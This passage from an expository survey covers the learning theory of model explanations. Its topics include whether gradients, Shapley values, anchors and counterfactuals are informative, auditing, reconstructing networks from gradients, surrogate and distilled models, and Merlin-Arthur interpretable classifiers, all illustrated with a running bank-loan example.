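A class that can produce any labels scores 1, while a class with a single function scores 0 because it agrees with half of the coin tosses on average.

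For the loan example, suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and n = 1. The 128 functions that approve our applicant all output +1 for (1,1,0), so the score averages 0 when that is the random input. For each of the other seven inputs, at least one of these functions matches the coin, so the score is 1. The complexity is therefore 7/8. The reason "income and savings suffice" also fixes the output for (1,1,1), which lowers the complexity to 3/4.

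The table compares this with an applicant who knows that extra features never hurt. Only the 20 monotone functions have this property. Each row after the first adds one explanation to the prediction.

| What the applicant learns | All functions left | R₁ | Monotone functions left | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval itself | 128 | 7/8 | 14 | 3/4 |
| Income and savings suffice | 64 | 3/4 | 14 | 3/4 |
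| Without income, the bank would have refused | 64 | 3/4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| The Shapley values 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the applicant who expects a monotone rule, the sufficient reason is trivial and the contrastive one is informative. The Shapley values determine the rule in both cases. They add up to the output minus the average output, so the bank must approve exactly four of the eight inputs. Of the 35 such rules that approve (1,1,0), only the two-out-of-three rule gives these three scores.

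### Gradients

Many explanation tools for neural networks use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If the model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input. The recipient can then compute b = f(x₀) − w·x₀ and so knows the whole function. F_explain contains only f, so its complexity is 0.

For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove this by showing that any function g in F_predict has a substitute in F_explain that fits the sample equally well. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a random sample x₁, …, xₙ almost certainly doesn't contain x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains no sample points. The substitute equals f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth transition in between. It therefore has the same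 value and gradient as f at x₀ and agrees with g on every sample point. Since this works for every g and every set of labels, the two classes have the same complexity.

The substitute may have to bend very sharply inside the ball. Limiting the slope alone doesn't prevent this. But if the gradient can change only at a limited rate β, a slope of s in some direction at x₀ guarantees that moving a distance t in that direction changes the output by at least

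s·t − (β/2)·t².

Suppose a loan score rises with savings at slope 0.5, where savings run from 0 to 1. With β = 10, any increase in savings of less than 0.1 is certain to raise the score. With β = 1,000, the guarantee covers only increases of less than 0.001. The gradient counts as informative in both cases.

Gradients can also be uninformative for nearly linear functions. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a small distance ε of a linear function but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at one input may then reflect only a wiggle rather than the nearby linear function.

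### Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP, the usual method for computing Shapley values, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous, even though Shapley values depend on the model's outputs far from x₀. SHAP replaces features of x₀ with values from random inputs and averages the results, so the scores depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A random sample almost certainly contains no such input. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore have a tiny leaf giving each sample point any label, while its outputs elsewhere keep the Shapley values fixed. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves for this if the sample is large enough, so SHAP becomes informative.

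An anchor is a box around x₀ and that box's precision. If the precision is below 1, a deep tree can again put tiny leaves around the sample points without changing the precision. If the precision is 1, every function in F_explain must give the same label to nearly all of the box.

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision on an input x₀ gives another input with the opposite decision. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such input to x₀, which guarantees that no closer input changes the decision. A weak counterfactual is any input with the opposite decision, typically one found by search. Günther and colleagues note that practical tools produce only weak ones.

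| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions with bounded slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
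| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions |

The paper's results on perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals contradict its original title, which claimed that informative explanations exist only for simple functions. The new title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, drops that claim. For the monotone loan rules, a reason with precision 1 rules out nothing, so the paper's discussion is also too strong in calling perfect anchors informative for every function class.

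### Three remedies

A provider can make explanations informative by using a model with limited curvature. Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers that are accurate despite low curvature, but add that classes of such models may still be quite complex. Ordinary ReLU networks don't have limited curvature, since their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. One can smooth the network before taking gradients, but *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) finds that this makes the explanations less faithful, because the simpler gradients describe the smoothed network rather than the original.

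The provider can also choose a simpler model, such as a shallow tree. High accuracy does not indicate that a model is simple enough. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that the quality of explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the model's decision boundaries than on its accuracy.

A provider can instead keep the model private and attest to how it behaves over a region. For gradients, this means stating a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The gradient is then informative for every differentiable function with bounded slope. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation with information on its robustness and validity, and instructions on what users may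 conclude from it. Someone still has to establish that the attested statement is true, which for a neural network can be as hard as checking a sufficient reason.

### Can attribution scores show what to change?

A refused applicant may ask a narrower question, such as whether more savings would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each feature a score and satisfy two conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, a chosen set of comparison inputs. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a baseline input to x₀.

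Suppose a model's output depends only on savings, and the baseline is a single applicant with no savings. The two conditions then force the score for savings to be f(x₀) − f(0). Now compare two models for an applicant with savings of 0.5:

- Model A outputs 0.4 for no savings and rises steadily with slope 0.4, so it outputs 0.6 for our applicant.
- Model B also starts at 0.4, climbs to 0.8 at savings of 0.25, and then falls with slope −0.8, so it also outputs 0.6 for our applicant.

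Both models give savings a score of 0.2, but saving more raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

The general theorem treats the user as somebody who has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x₀, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Any rule that uses only the scores satisfies

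specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing. The proof finds two models with the same score and opposite behaviour near x₀, as in our example. It assumes that the baseline extends outside this neighbourhood and that the model class contains enough piecewise linear functions, as the class of sufficiently large ReLU networks does.

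A nonzero gradient does answer this question for small enough changes, because its sign gives the direction of change. This doesn't conflict with the result that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions. How small the change must be depends on the model, so without a limit on curvature the recipient doesn't know how far the answer holds.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but wrong answers can be common even in a very simple class. In an example adapted from Bilodeau and colleagues, the models are f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and the output to be explained is at x = 1. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 1/2, the score is a/2 − 1, which is positive when a > 2. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 1/2. The signs disagree for every a between 1/2 and 2, which happens for about 29% of models.

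Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether explanations could predict the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both on which direction to move a feature and on whether the feature mattered locally. Simple gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent.

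*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that scores for groups of features can. But somebody who can query the model may not need scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model many times. Our applicant, for example, could submit the same application with slightly higher savings and see whether the result changes.

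### Auditing

An auditor may want to check whether explanations are true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider explanations that pair a region around the input with a simple classifier that supposedly matches the model there. The auditor, or a group of users who pool their information, sees only a list of inputs with their decisions and explanations.

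To test one explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from its region. Suppose there are 30 independent, uniformly distributed features, and a region covers half the range of each. The region then contains one input in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so even a million decisions will probably include none from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove lower bounds on the number of decisions the auditor needs, and a matching positive result that auditing works if the regions are reasonably large. They find that the regions are often far too small in practice. An audit also checks only whether the local classifiers match the model, so a provider could pass it with explanations that mislead in some other way.

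Explanations can help an auditor who trusts them to audit a model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask how many queries it takes to find out whether a classifier ever uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, but may need many pairs to find a rare effect.

For a linear classifier, one strong counterfactual is enough to determine the direction of the weights, because the shortest path from x₀ to the opposite decision is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If that path doesn't change the postcode, for example, the postcode has zero weight.

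Anchors can be useless for the same task. If the classifier approves whenever w·x is positive, it gives every positive multiple of x₀ the same decision, so an anchor that covers only these multiples adds no information beyond the decision on x₀. For such anchors, Yadav and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that is about the same as for learning the classifier without explanations. These upper bounds apply to particular auditing strategies, so they don't show that every strategy needs as many queries. In experiments, Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries.

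### Reconstructing a network from gradients

Gradients can also reveal an entire neural network. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, give an algorithm that provably learns a ReLU network with one hidden layer from its gradients at chosen inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features and is close to the minimum possible for a network of that size. In experiments, their practical methods needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used only predictions. A bank that wants to keep its model secret would therefore risk exposing it by giving explanations of this kind.

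Each hidden unit in the network has a weight vector and is active on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. The gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. If we move along a line through the input space, the gradient stays constant until we cross a boundary, then jumps by that unit's scaled weight vector, up to sign. We can find the jumps by repeatedly halving the interval between two points with different gradients. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the gradient at one point on the line shows which units are active there, which determines the signs. With 1,000 features, each gradient contains 1,000 numbers, so one jump reveals what might take about 1,000 separate predictions to learn.

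This is consistent with the result that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions. A network with 20 hidden units has only 20 boundaries, so it can't change its behaviour in a tiny ball around every queried input and still fit arbitrary labels elsewhere. If the network can have any number of units, some network matches any finite set of gradients together with any labels at other inputs. The reconstruction also uses many queries at inputs the attacker chooses, while an applicant usually gets one explanation for one input.

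More explanations don't help if the class is rich enough. With 100 gradients of an arbitrary differentiable function, we can modify the function in 100 small balls instead of one. Günther and colleagues state more generally that a set of uninformative explanations is always uninformative, but this doesn't follow from their definition. For example, with all 256 loan rules and n = 1, the applicant could learn that the bank treats (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) alike, and also that it approves at least one of them. Either fact alone leaves the complexity at 7/8, because the bank could still approve or reject any single input other than (1,1,0). Together they show that the bank approves both, and the complexity falls to 5/8.

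### Is lower complexity the right criterion?

Whether an explanation counts as informative can depend on the sample size n. If the bank adds that neither income nor savings would suffice alone, the number of possible loan rules falls from 64 to 36. With n = 1 the complexity stays at 3/4, but with n = 2 it falls, because none of the 36 rules approves both (1,0,0) and (1,0,1).

The criterion also accepts explanations of almost no value. A perfect anchor that covers one applicant in a million counts as informative for deep trees, although it will hardly ever help predict a decision. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition detects whether an explanation is informative but not how informative it is, and they leave measuring the amount to future work.

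A more serious problem is that the criterion rejects explanations that are plainly useful. Suppose an anchor covers half of all applicants and has precision 0.99. The criterion counts it as uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, yet somebody who knows the anchor can predict the decision for a random applicant it covers with 99% accuracy. This happens because Rademacher complexity lets us pick the function after seeing the sample, and for any finite sample, some tree with precision 0.99 has all its exceptions at the sample points.

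Another measure is the error rate the recipient can guarantee on a new random input, whichever of the remaining functions is the true one. For deep trees, a recipient who knows only the prediction at x₀ can guarantee nothing better than 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. With the anchor, the recipient can predict the same decision inside the box and flip a coin outside it, which guarantees an error rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50%, or 25.5%.

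By this criterion, a gradient is still uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions, but SHAP can be informative for deep trees. If the model outputs +1 or −1, the prediction and the Shapley values reveal the average output and therefore the approval rate. Someone who learns that the bank approves 90% of applicants can predict approval every time and be wrong for only 10% of them. A refused applicant still can't tell from the Shapley values whether more savings would help.

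Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The 99% anchor shows that it isn't necessary, at least as they define it. They are right that it isn't sufficient, because their definition ignores the work of extracting the information. For example, the three Shapley values determine the bank's rule among all 256 functions, but an applicant would have to search through those functions to find it. With 30 yes/no features, there are far too many functions to search one by one.

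## Can a simpler model learned from a network explain it?

The bank could do the search itself and give the applicant a surrogate model of its network. A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. Finding one is a learning problem in which the network is the function to be learned and the hypothesis class contains only readable models, such as small decision trees, lists of rules or automata.

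For the two-out-of-three rule, a tree that tests only income gives the bank's decision for six of the eight possible applicants. No tree of depth two does better, but a tree of depth three can match the rule exactly.

### Does a readable imitation exist?

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies when shallow decision trees can imitate a classifier c. The questions in each tree come from a class H of simple rules, such as "does the applicant have an income?". Let depth(ε, P) be the depth of the shallowest tree that disagrees with c on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a distribution P.

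The classifier is approximable by H if this depth is finite for every P and every ε > 0. It is interpretable by H if a single function r bounds the depth, so that depth(ε, P) ≤ r(ε) for every P and all small enough ε, where "small enough" may depend on P. If H has finite VC dimension, exactly one of three statements is true:

1. c is not approximable by H.
2. c is approximable but not interpretable by H.
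3. There is a constant κ, depending only on c and H, such that trees of depth at most κ achieve every error ε > 0 under every distribution.

A disc in the plane illustrates all three. Suppose c is 1 inside the disc and 0 outside, and each node of the tree tests which side of a line in H a point lies on. If H contains only vertical lines, every tree gives the same output for a point in the disc and a point directly above it outside the disc, so c is not approximable. If H contains all lines, some tree approximates the disc under any given distribution. But the tree needs more lines as the inputs concentrate near the circle, so no bound on the number of lines holds for all distributions. Now suppose inputs never fall in a thin ring just outside the disc. Then a polygon that contains the disc and whose edges stay within the ring makes no errors. For a disc of radius 1 and a ring of width 0.1,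 a regular octagon is enough, which gives a tree of depth at most eight.

There are no cases between the second and third. If a depth that grows like log(1/ε), or even like 1/ε, is enough, then a constant depth is also enough. The proof uses boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose that, under every distribution, some tree of a fixed depth beats a coin flip by a fixed margin. By the minimax theorem of game theory, for any finite set of inputs there is a random mixture of such trees that classifies each input correctly with probability above 1/2 by that margin. A majority vote among a fixed number of trees from the mixture is then right on all of these inputs. Stacking the trees turns the vote into a single tree, whose depth is also fixed. The finite VC dimension of H extends the result from finite sets to arbitrary distributions.

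For example, the bank's rule is the majority vote of three trees, each of which checks a different feature and approves applicants who have it. For every applicant, a randomly chosen one of these trees is right with probability at least 2/3. Stacking the three trees gives a single tree of depth three that matches the rule exactly.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the tree, and κ can be so large that the tree is impossible to read. With finitely many yes/no features, the third case always holds, because a tree can test every feature. Suppose a bank records 30 yes/no features for each applicant and approves those who have an odd number of them. Any tree that tests fewer than 30 features is right only half the time on uniformly random applicants, so κ is 30, and a full tree of that depth has about a billion leaves. Bressan and colleagues prove that if H has infinite VC dimension, the depth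 for interpretable classifiers grows at most like log(1/ε), and they leave open whether it can always be constant.

### Shorter descriptions must err somewhere

Algorithmic information theory measures simplicity without assuming a tree or any other particular kind of model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025) points out in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation with a shorter program than the model's shortest one must disagree with the model on some input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program would not be the shortest.

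Very little follows from this about approximate explanations. Suppose a bank with 30 features approves everyone who has income and savings, except for one arbitrary combination of the other features. Describing that combination takes roughly 30 bits, and leaving it out gives a shorter explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a billion. Even a function with no pattern has a shorter approximation. A program that stores 90% of a long random table of outputs, and answers yes for the rest, is about 10% shorter than the table and wrong on only about 5% of inputs.

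### Extracting a model with queries

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata from queries. A finite automaton reads an input one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and outputs yes or no depending on the state it ends in. L* uses membership queries, which return the output for a chosen string, and equivalence queries, which either confirm that a proposed automaton is correct or return a string on which it is wrong.

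Suppose a bank reads a customer's payment history, with p for a paid month and m for a missed one, and rejects anyone who has ever missed two months in a row.

1. L* queries the empty history, p and m. The bank accepts all three, so the first proposal is an automaton that accepts everything.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample mm.
3. The empty history and m must now lead to different states, because adding another m leads to acceptance in one case and rejection in the other.
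4. A few more membership queries give an automaton with three states: no miss last month, a miss last month, and permanent rejection. The next equivalence query confirms it.

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning an automaton with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

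Membership queries to a neural network are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard. If the inputs are yes/no features, checking equivalence is in coNP, because a single input on which the network and the proposed model disagree refutes the proposal. If the network accepts strings of any length, no finite number of tests can rule out a disagreement on some longer string.

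In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav approximated equivalence queries by looking inside the network. A recurrent network passes a vector of numbers from each symbol to the next. The researchers divided the space of these vectors into regions, which turned the network into a rough automaton, and compared this with the automaton L* proposed. When the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, the string was a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and needed splitting. The method found strings that networks misclassified despite perfect accuracy on their test data. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

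Random testing gives a guarantee that doesn't need access to the internals. For the i-th equivalence query, we draw

(1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

random inputs and accept the proposal if it agrees with the network on all of them. A proposal with error above ε passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, so the probability of ever accepting such a proposal is at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extracted decision trees with PAC guarantees from BERT-based language models, and the trees indicated gender bias about occupations.

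Such a guarantee covers only the distribution of the test inputs and does not rule out rare errors. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can learn certain functions from membership queries, even approximately.

### Using the network's activations

Someone who has the network's weights can do more than query it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines a version of PAC learning for this situation. A source class F is (ε, δ)-distillable into a target class G with n samples if there is an algorithm that, given any f in F and n random inputs from any distribution, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a function in G that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. A PAC learner would get only the outputs of f on the n inputs, not f itself. Distillation is never harder than learning, because anyone who has f can compute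 those outputs.

Learning a simpler model can be much easier when we can query the network than when we have only random examples. Suppose a network has 100 yes/no features but its output depends on only three of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy random examples takes time that grows like d³ for d features, or about a million steps here. If we can query the network, we can start with one approved and one refused applicant and repeatedly halve the set of features on which they differ, keeping one approved and the other refused. This finds a relevant feature in about seven queries. Once we have found all three, we can query the network on their eight combinations to learn the whole function.

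Small decision trees are harder, because finding them is NP-hard even with query access. Boix-Adserà gets around this by also using the network's activations φ(x), the outputs of its internal units on input x. Each path down from the root of a tree imposes a list of conditions, such as "income and no savings". The linear representation property says that for each such path S there is a weight vector w_S, with length at most some bound τ, such that for every input x

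w_S·φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies all conditions in S, and 0 otherwise.

Under this assumption, the algorithm builds the tree as follows.

1. Start with the empty path, which has no conditions.
2. Extend each path by one more condition, trying both values of every unused feature.
3. For each extended path, fit a linear function that predicts from the activations whether an input satisfies the conditions. Keep the paths for which this works, and return to step 2 until the paths are long enough.
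4. Combine the paths into the tree that best matches the network's outputs.

Without step 3, the number of paths would grow very rapidly. Boix-Adserà proves that activations of bounded size can represent only a limited number of paths with bounded weights, and that this number doesn't depend on the number of features. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of internal units, the size of the tree, τ and 1/ε. For general distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth r. By contrast, researchers conjecture that the time needed to learn such a tree from random examples grows like d raised to a power proportional to r. The slow search already happened during the network's training, and distillation reuses its results.

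Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees over 100 features, with five trees of each depth, and then tried to recover the trees from the networks.

| Tree depth | Paths kept per round | Accuracy of recovered trees | Share of all possible paths tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

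The last row still required about 540,000 linear fits per tree. The experiments also used training data labelled by trees, which guaranteed that a small tree existed.

The theorem depends heavily on the linearity assumption, which fails for the network that adds the three loan features and compares the sum with 1.5. All its internal units give the same values for (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), since both sums are 2, so no linear function of these units can compute whether an applicant has both income and savings. The network that checks pairs has identical outputs, but one of its units computes exactly that condition. Boix-Adserà cites extensive evidence that trained networks represent high-level features linearly, but the theorem requires a linear representation of every path of one particular tree.

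*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes a related assumption for distilling a large model into a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and their connections. It assumes that one more linear layer on top of the large model's activations could solve the task.

If we ignore computing time, distillation needs few samples whenever the target class can match every source model to any accuracy. For countable classes, it needs on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) samples, however rich the classes are. But there may be no small tree that closely matches a trained network. The goal is then to find a tree nearly as good as the best one, and for some target classes no finite number of samples is enough.

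### Do local surrogates hold on new inputs?

When no small model can imitate the whole network, one can fit a separate simple model around each input. LIME does this by generating new points near the input and running the network on them. Other tools, such as MAPLE, reuse a fixed dataset and give more weight to nearby examples. If few examples are nearby, the simple model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about a new input in the same area.

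Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, bound this risk. Their measure of error starts from a realistic input x, picks a random neighbour x′, and takes the squared difference between the network's output on x and the prediction for x by the simple model fitted around x′. The usual measure does the reverse, testing the simple model for a realistic input on a random neighbour, which may look like nothing in the data. With m training examples, the average error on new inputs satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

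error on new inputs ≤ error on the training examples + ρ·R.

R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple models and falls like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if they are all separate, in which case the bound does not improve with more data.

In a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers a fraction q of the inputs, ρ is 1/√q, so ρ·R falls like 1/√(qm). Since qm is the expected number of examples in one neighbourhood, the bound behaves as if each explanation were learned only from the examples in its own neighbourhood. With 10,000 examples and neighbourhoods that cover 1% of inputs, qm is 100. A lack of nearby inputs therefore makes local explanations hard to learn from data as well as hard to audit.

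Li and colleagues also prove that the network's own error on new data is at most on the order of its training error, plus the error of its local explanations, plus ρ·R. A network that simple models can approximate well over large neighbourhoods therefore can't overfit badly.

*A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) reports that, on standard regression datasets, some neighbourhoods were wide enough for ρ to grow only like m^0.2 while the explanations still fitted the training data reasonably well. Widening the neighbourhoods also narrowed the gap between training and test error. According to the paper, the bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data.

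### Learning probabilistic explanations

A sufficient reason doesn't show how strongly or in which direction each feature affects the output. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace the set of features with a linear function that has at most k nonzero weights and must reproduce the model's output on the input x exactly. In their example, a bank charges an applicant 8% interest. The explanation gives low debt a weight of −3 points and a long credit history a weight of −11. Each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent. The applicant has low debt but a short history, so the contributions are −3 and +11, which add up to the 8% rate.

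The explanation w is relevant if the model gives similar outputs for x and for other inputs z with the same weighted sum, w·z = w·x. Finding the most relevant explanation of a neural network is NPᴾᴾ-hard. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between w·z and the model's output on random inputs z. It is easier to work with because we can estimate it from a sample.

A short argument connects the two errors. Suppose we generate z by flipping each feature of x independently with probability p, where p is at most 1/2. With probability (1 − p)ᵏ, none of the k features in the explanation flips, so w·z equals w·x with at least this probability. Whenever the two sums are equal, w·z is also equal to the model's output on x, and the fidelity error already counts the difference between the outputs on x and z. Averaging over only these inputs can increase the error by at most a factor of

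1/(1 − p)ᵏ.

For four features, the factor is about 1.2 if p = 0.05, but 16 if the inputs are uniformly random, so the guarantee is useful mainly near x. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal explanation is polynomial in k and 1/ε and logarithmic in the number of features. This sample bound assumes an exact solver, which could not prove optimality on the largest benchmarks. A faster approximate method performed almost as well.

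In experiments, these explanations consistently had lower relevance error than LIME's. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, but its explanations didn't reproduce the output being explained. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods because they are designed to improve relevance.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a set of at most k features that best determines the model's decisions on average over all inputs. Greedy selection has guarantees for this problem when the average is over a fixed dataset, but Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space. They instead assume that features are independent and that every combination of values can occur.

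Their method writes the model as a sum of products of features. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, the two-out-of-three rule is

½·income + ½·savings + ½·guarantor − ½·income·savings·guarantor.

If inputs are uniformly random, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Let W(K) be the sum of the squares for the products that use only features in K. The average precision of K is then (1 + W(K))/2. For income and guarantor, W(K) is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the average precision is 3/4, as before.

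The algorithm uses queries to find the large coefficients. It estimates the total weight of groups of products at once and discards groups with little weight. Only a few groups can have much weight, because the total is 1. The algorithm then drops features with little influence and searches all small subsets of the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the best average precision for k features. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in k.

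Like Anchors, greedy selection can fail when features matter only in combination, for example when the output depends on whether an even number of them are present. On such functions, Koriche and Bounia's method found the best set in all 130 runs, while greedy selection found it in 7 of the 120 runs that involved more than one feature.

The new method's advantage over greedy selection was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211, but greedy selection never fell short by more than 0.018. Greedy selection finished in a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for five features on the five datasets reported in detail.

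The theoretical guarantee was also very weak in these experiments, because ε was 0.35. On a German credit dataset, the best three features were checking account status, loan duration and savings, with an average precision of about 75%. The guaranteed precision in this case is only 40%, while using no features gives at least 50%. Lowering ε requires many more samples, since the number needed grows like 1/ε⁴.

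A set of features shows which facts matter but not what decision they lead to. Someone with query access can turn the set into a surrogate model by recording the original model's most common decision for each combination of the chosen features' values. On the credit data, the surrogate is a table with eight entries. Its error is at most one minus the average precision, or about 25%.

### Imitation and mechanism

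The network that adds features and the network that checks pairs compute the same function, so they have the same best surrogate. A tree that splits on income first doesn't describe the steps of either network. A surrogate can even use a feature that the network ignores. Suppose everyone in certain postcodes has an income and nobody elsewhere does. A tree that splits on income then gives the same output, for every real applicant, as a network that checks only whether the applicant lives in one of those postcodes. A sample of real applicants can't reveal the difference because none of them break the pattern, so finding it requires queries about hypothetical applicants who do.

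*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that explanations fitted to a finished model are often unreliable in the high-stakes settings that call for them. She recommends models that people can read from the start, such as sparse decision trees. If a small surrogate tree matches the bank's network almost perfectly, the bank could use the tree instead, but otherwise some applicants will get a wrong explanation.

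For some purposes, though, prediction is enough. A tree that correctly predicts a network's loan decisions 97% of the time is useful to someone deciding whether to apply, even if the network works differently. An auditor can use a surrogate to find suspicious rules and then test them on the network.

A surrogate can also test a hypothesis about how a network works, if the surrogate's model class has the hypothesised structure built in. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) proposes distilling a trained network into such a class. If the surrogate reproduces the network's behaviour, that structure is sufficient for the behaviour, though the network may still produce it in some other way.

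## Can a recipient check an explanation from a source it does not trust?

A surrogate or a sufficient reason may come from a bank that would rather hide how it decides. One test of such an explanation is whether it helps anyone predict the decision. Researchers have built classifiers on this idea. One network, the selector, picks out a small part of the input, and a second network has to name the class from that part alone. Training rewards both networks for accuracy.

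The test fails if the two networks learn a shared code. Suppose we want to classify photographs of boats and islands, and every photograph also contains some sea and sky. The selector can classify each photograph itself, then signal the class by cutting out a piece of sea for a boat or a piece of sky for an island. The second network outputs "boat" when it gets sea and "island" when it gets sky, so it's always right. But a person can't infer the class from a piece of sea, because island photographs contain just as much of it.

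Yu and colleagues pointed out this failure in 2019. That year, Chang and colleagues proposed adding a second selector that tries to fool the classifier, but their analysis assumed that features are independent and that selectors play perfectly. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions and proves a numerical bound on how informative the selected features are.

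### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The names come from a type of interactive proof in which the prover, Merlin, sends the verifier, Arthur, a single message. In the classifier, Merlin sees an input and its class and selects a feature, which can be any part of the input, such as some of the pixels in an image or the entry "income: yes" in a loan application. Merlin wants Arthur to name the correct class. Morgana also selects a feature, but she wants Arthur to name the wrong class. Arthur sees one feature, doesn't know who sent it, and can answer "don't know" instead of naming a class.

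Morgana makes the sea-and-sky code useless. Given a photograph of an island, she sends a piece of sea, and Arthur wrongly answers "boat". To avoid such errors, he has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something that Morgana can't find in photographs from the other class, such as part of a hull.

Two error rates measure how well this works:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the correct class when Merlin selects the feature.
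- The soundness error ε_s is the share of inputs for which Arthur names the wrong class when Morgana selects the feature.

If the failure rate differs between the two classes, the higher one counts. An answer of "don't know" counts as a failure when Merlin sends the feature but not when Morgana does. Anyone with test data can estimate both rates, just as they would estimate accuracy.

Suppose the classes are the decisions of our bank's two-out-of-three rule, and Merlin may send two features. He sends two yeses for each approved applicant and two noes for each refused one. Morgana can't find two yeses in a refused applicant or two noes in an approved one, so she never succeeds and both error rates are 0. Each pair Merlin sends is a sufficient reason for the decision. If he may send only one feature, no strategy is perfect, because each answer to each of the three questions occurs among both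 approved and refused applicants.

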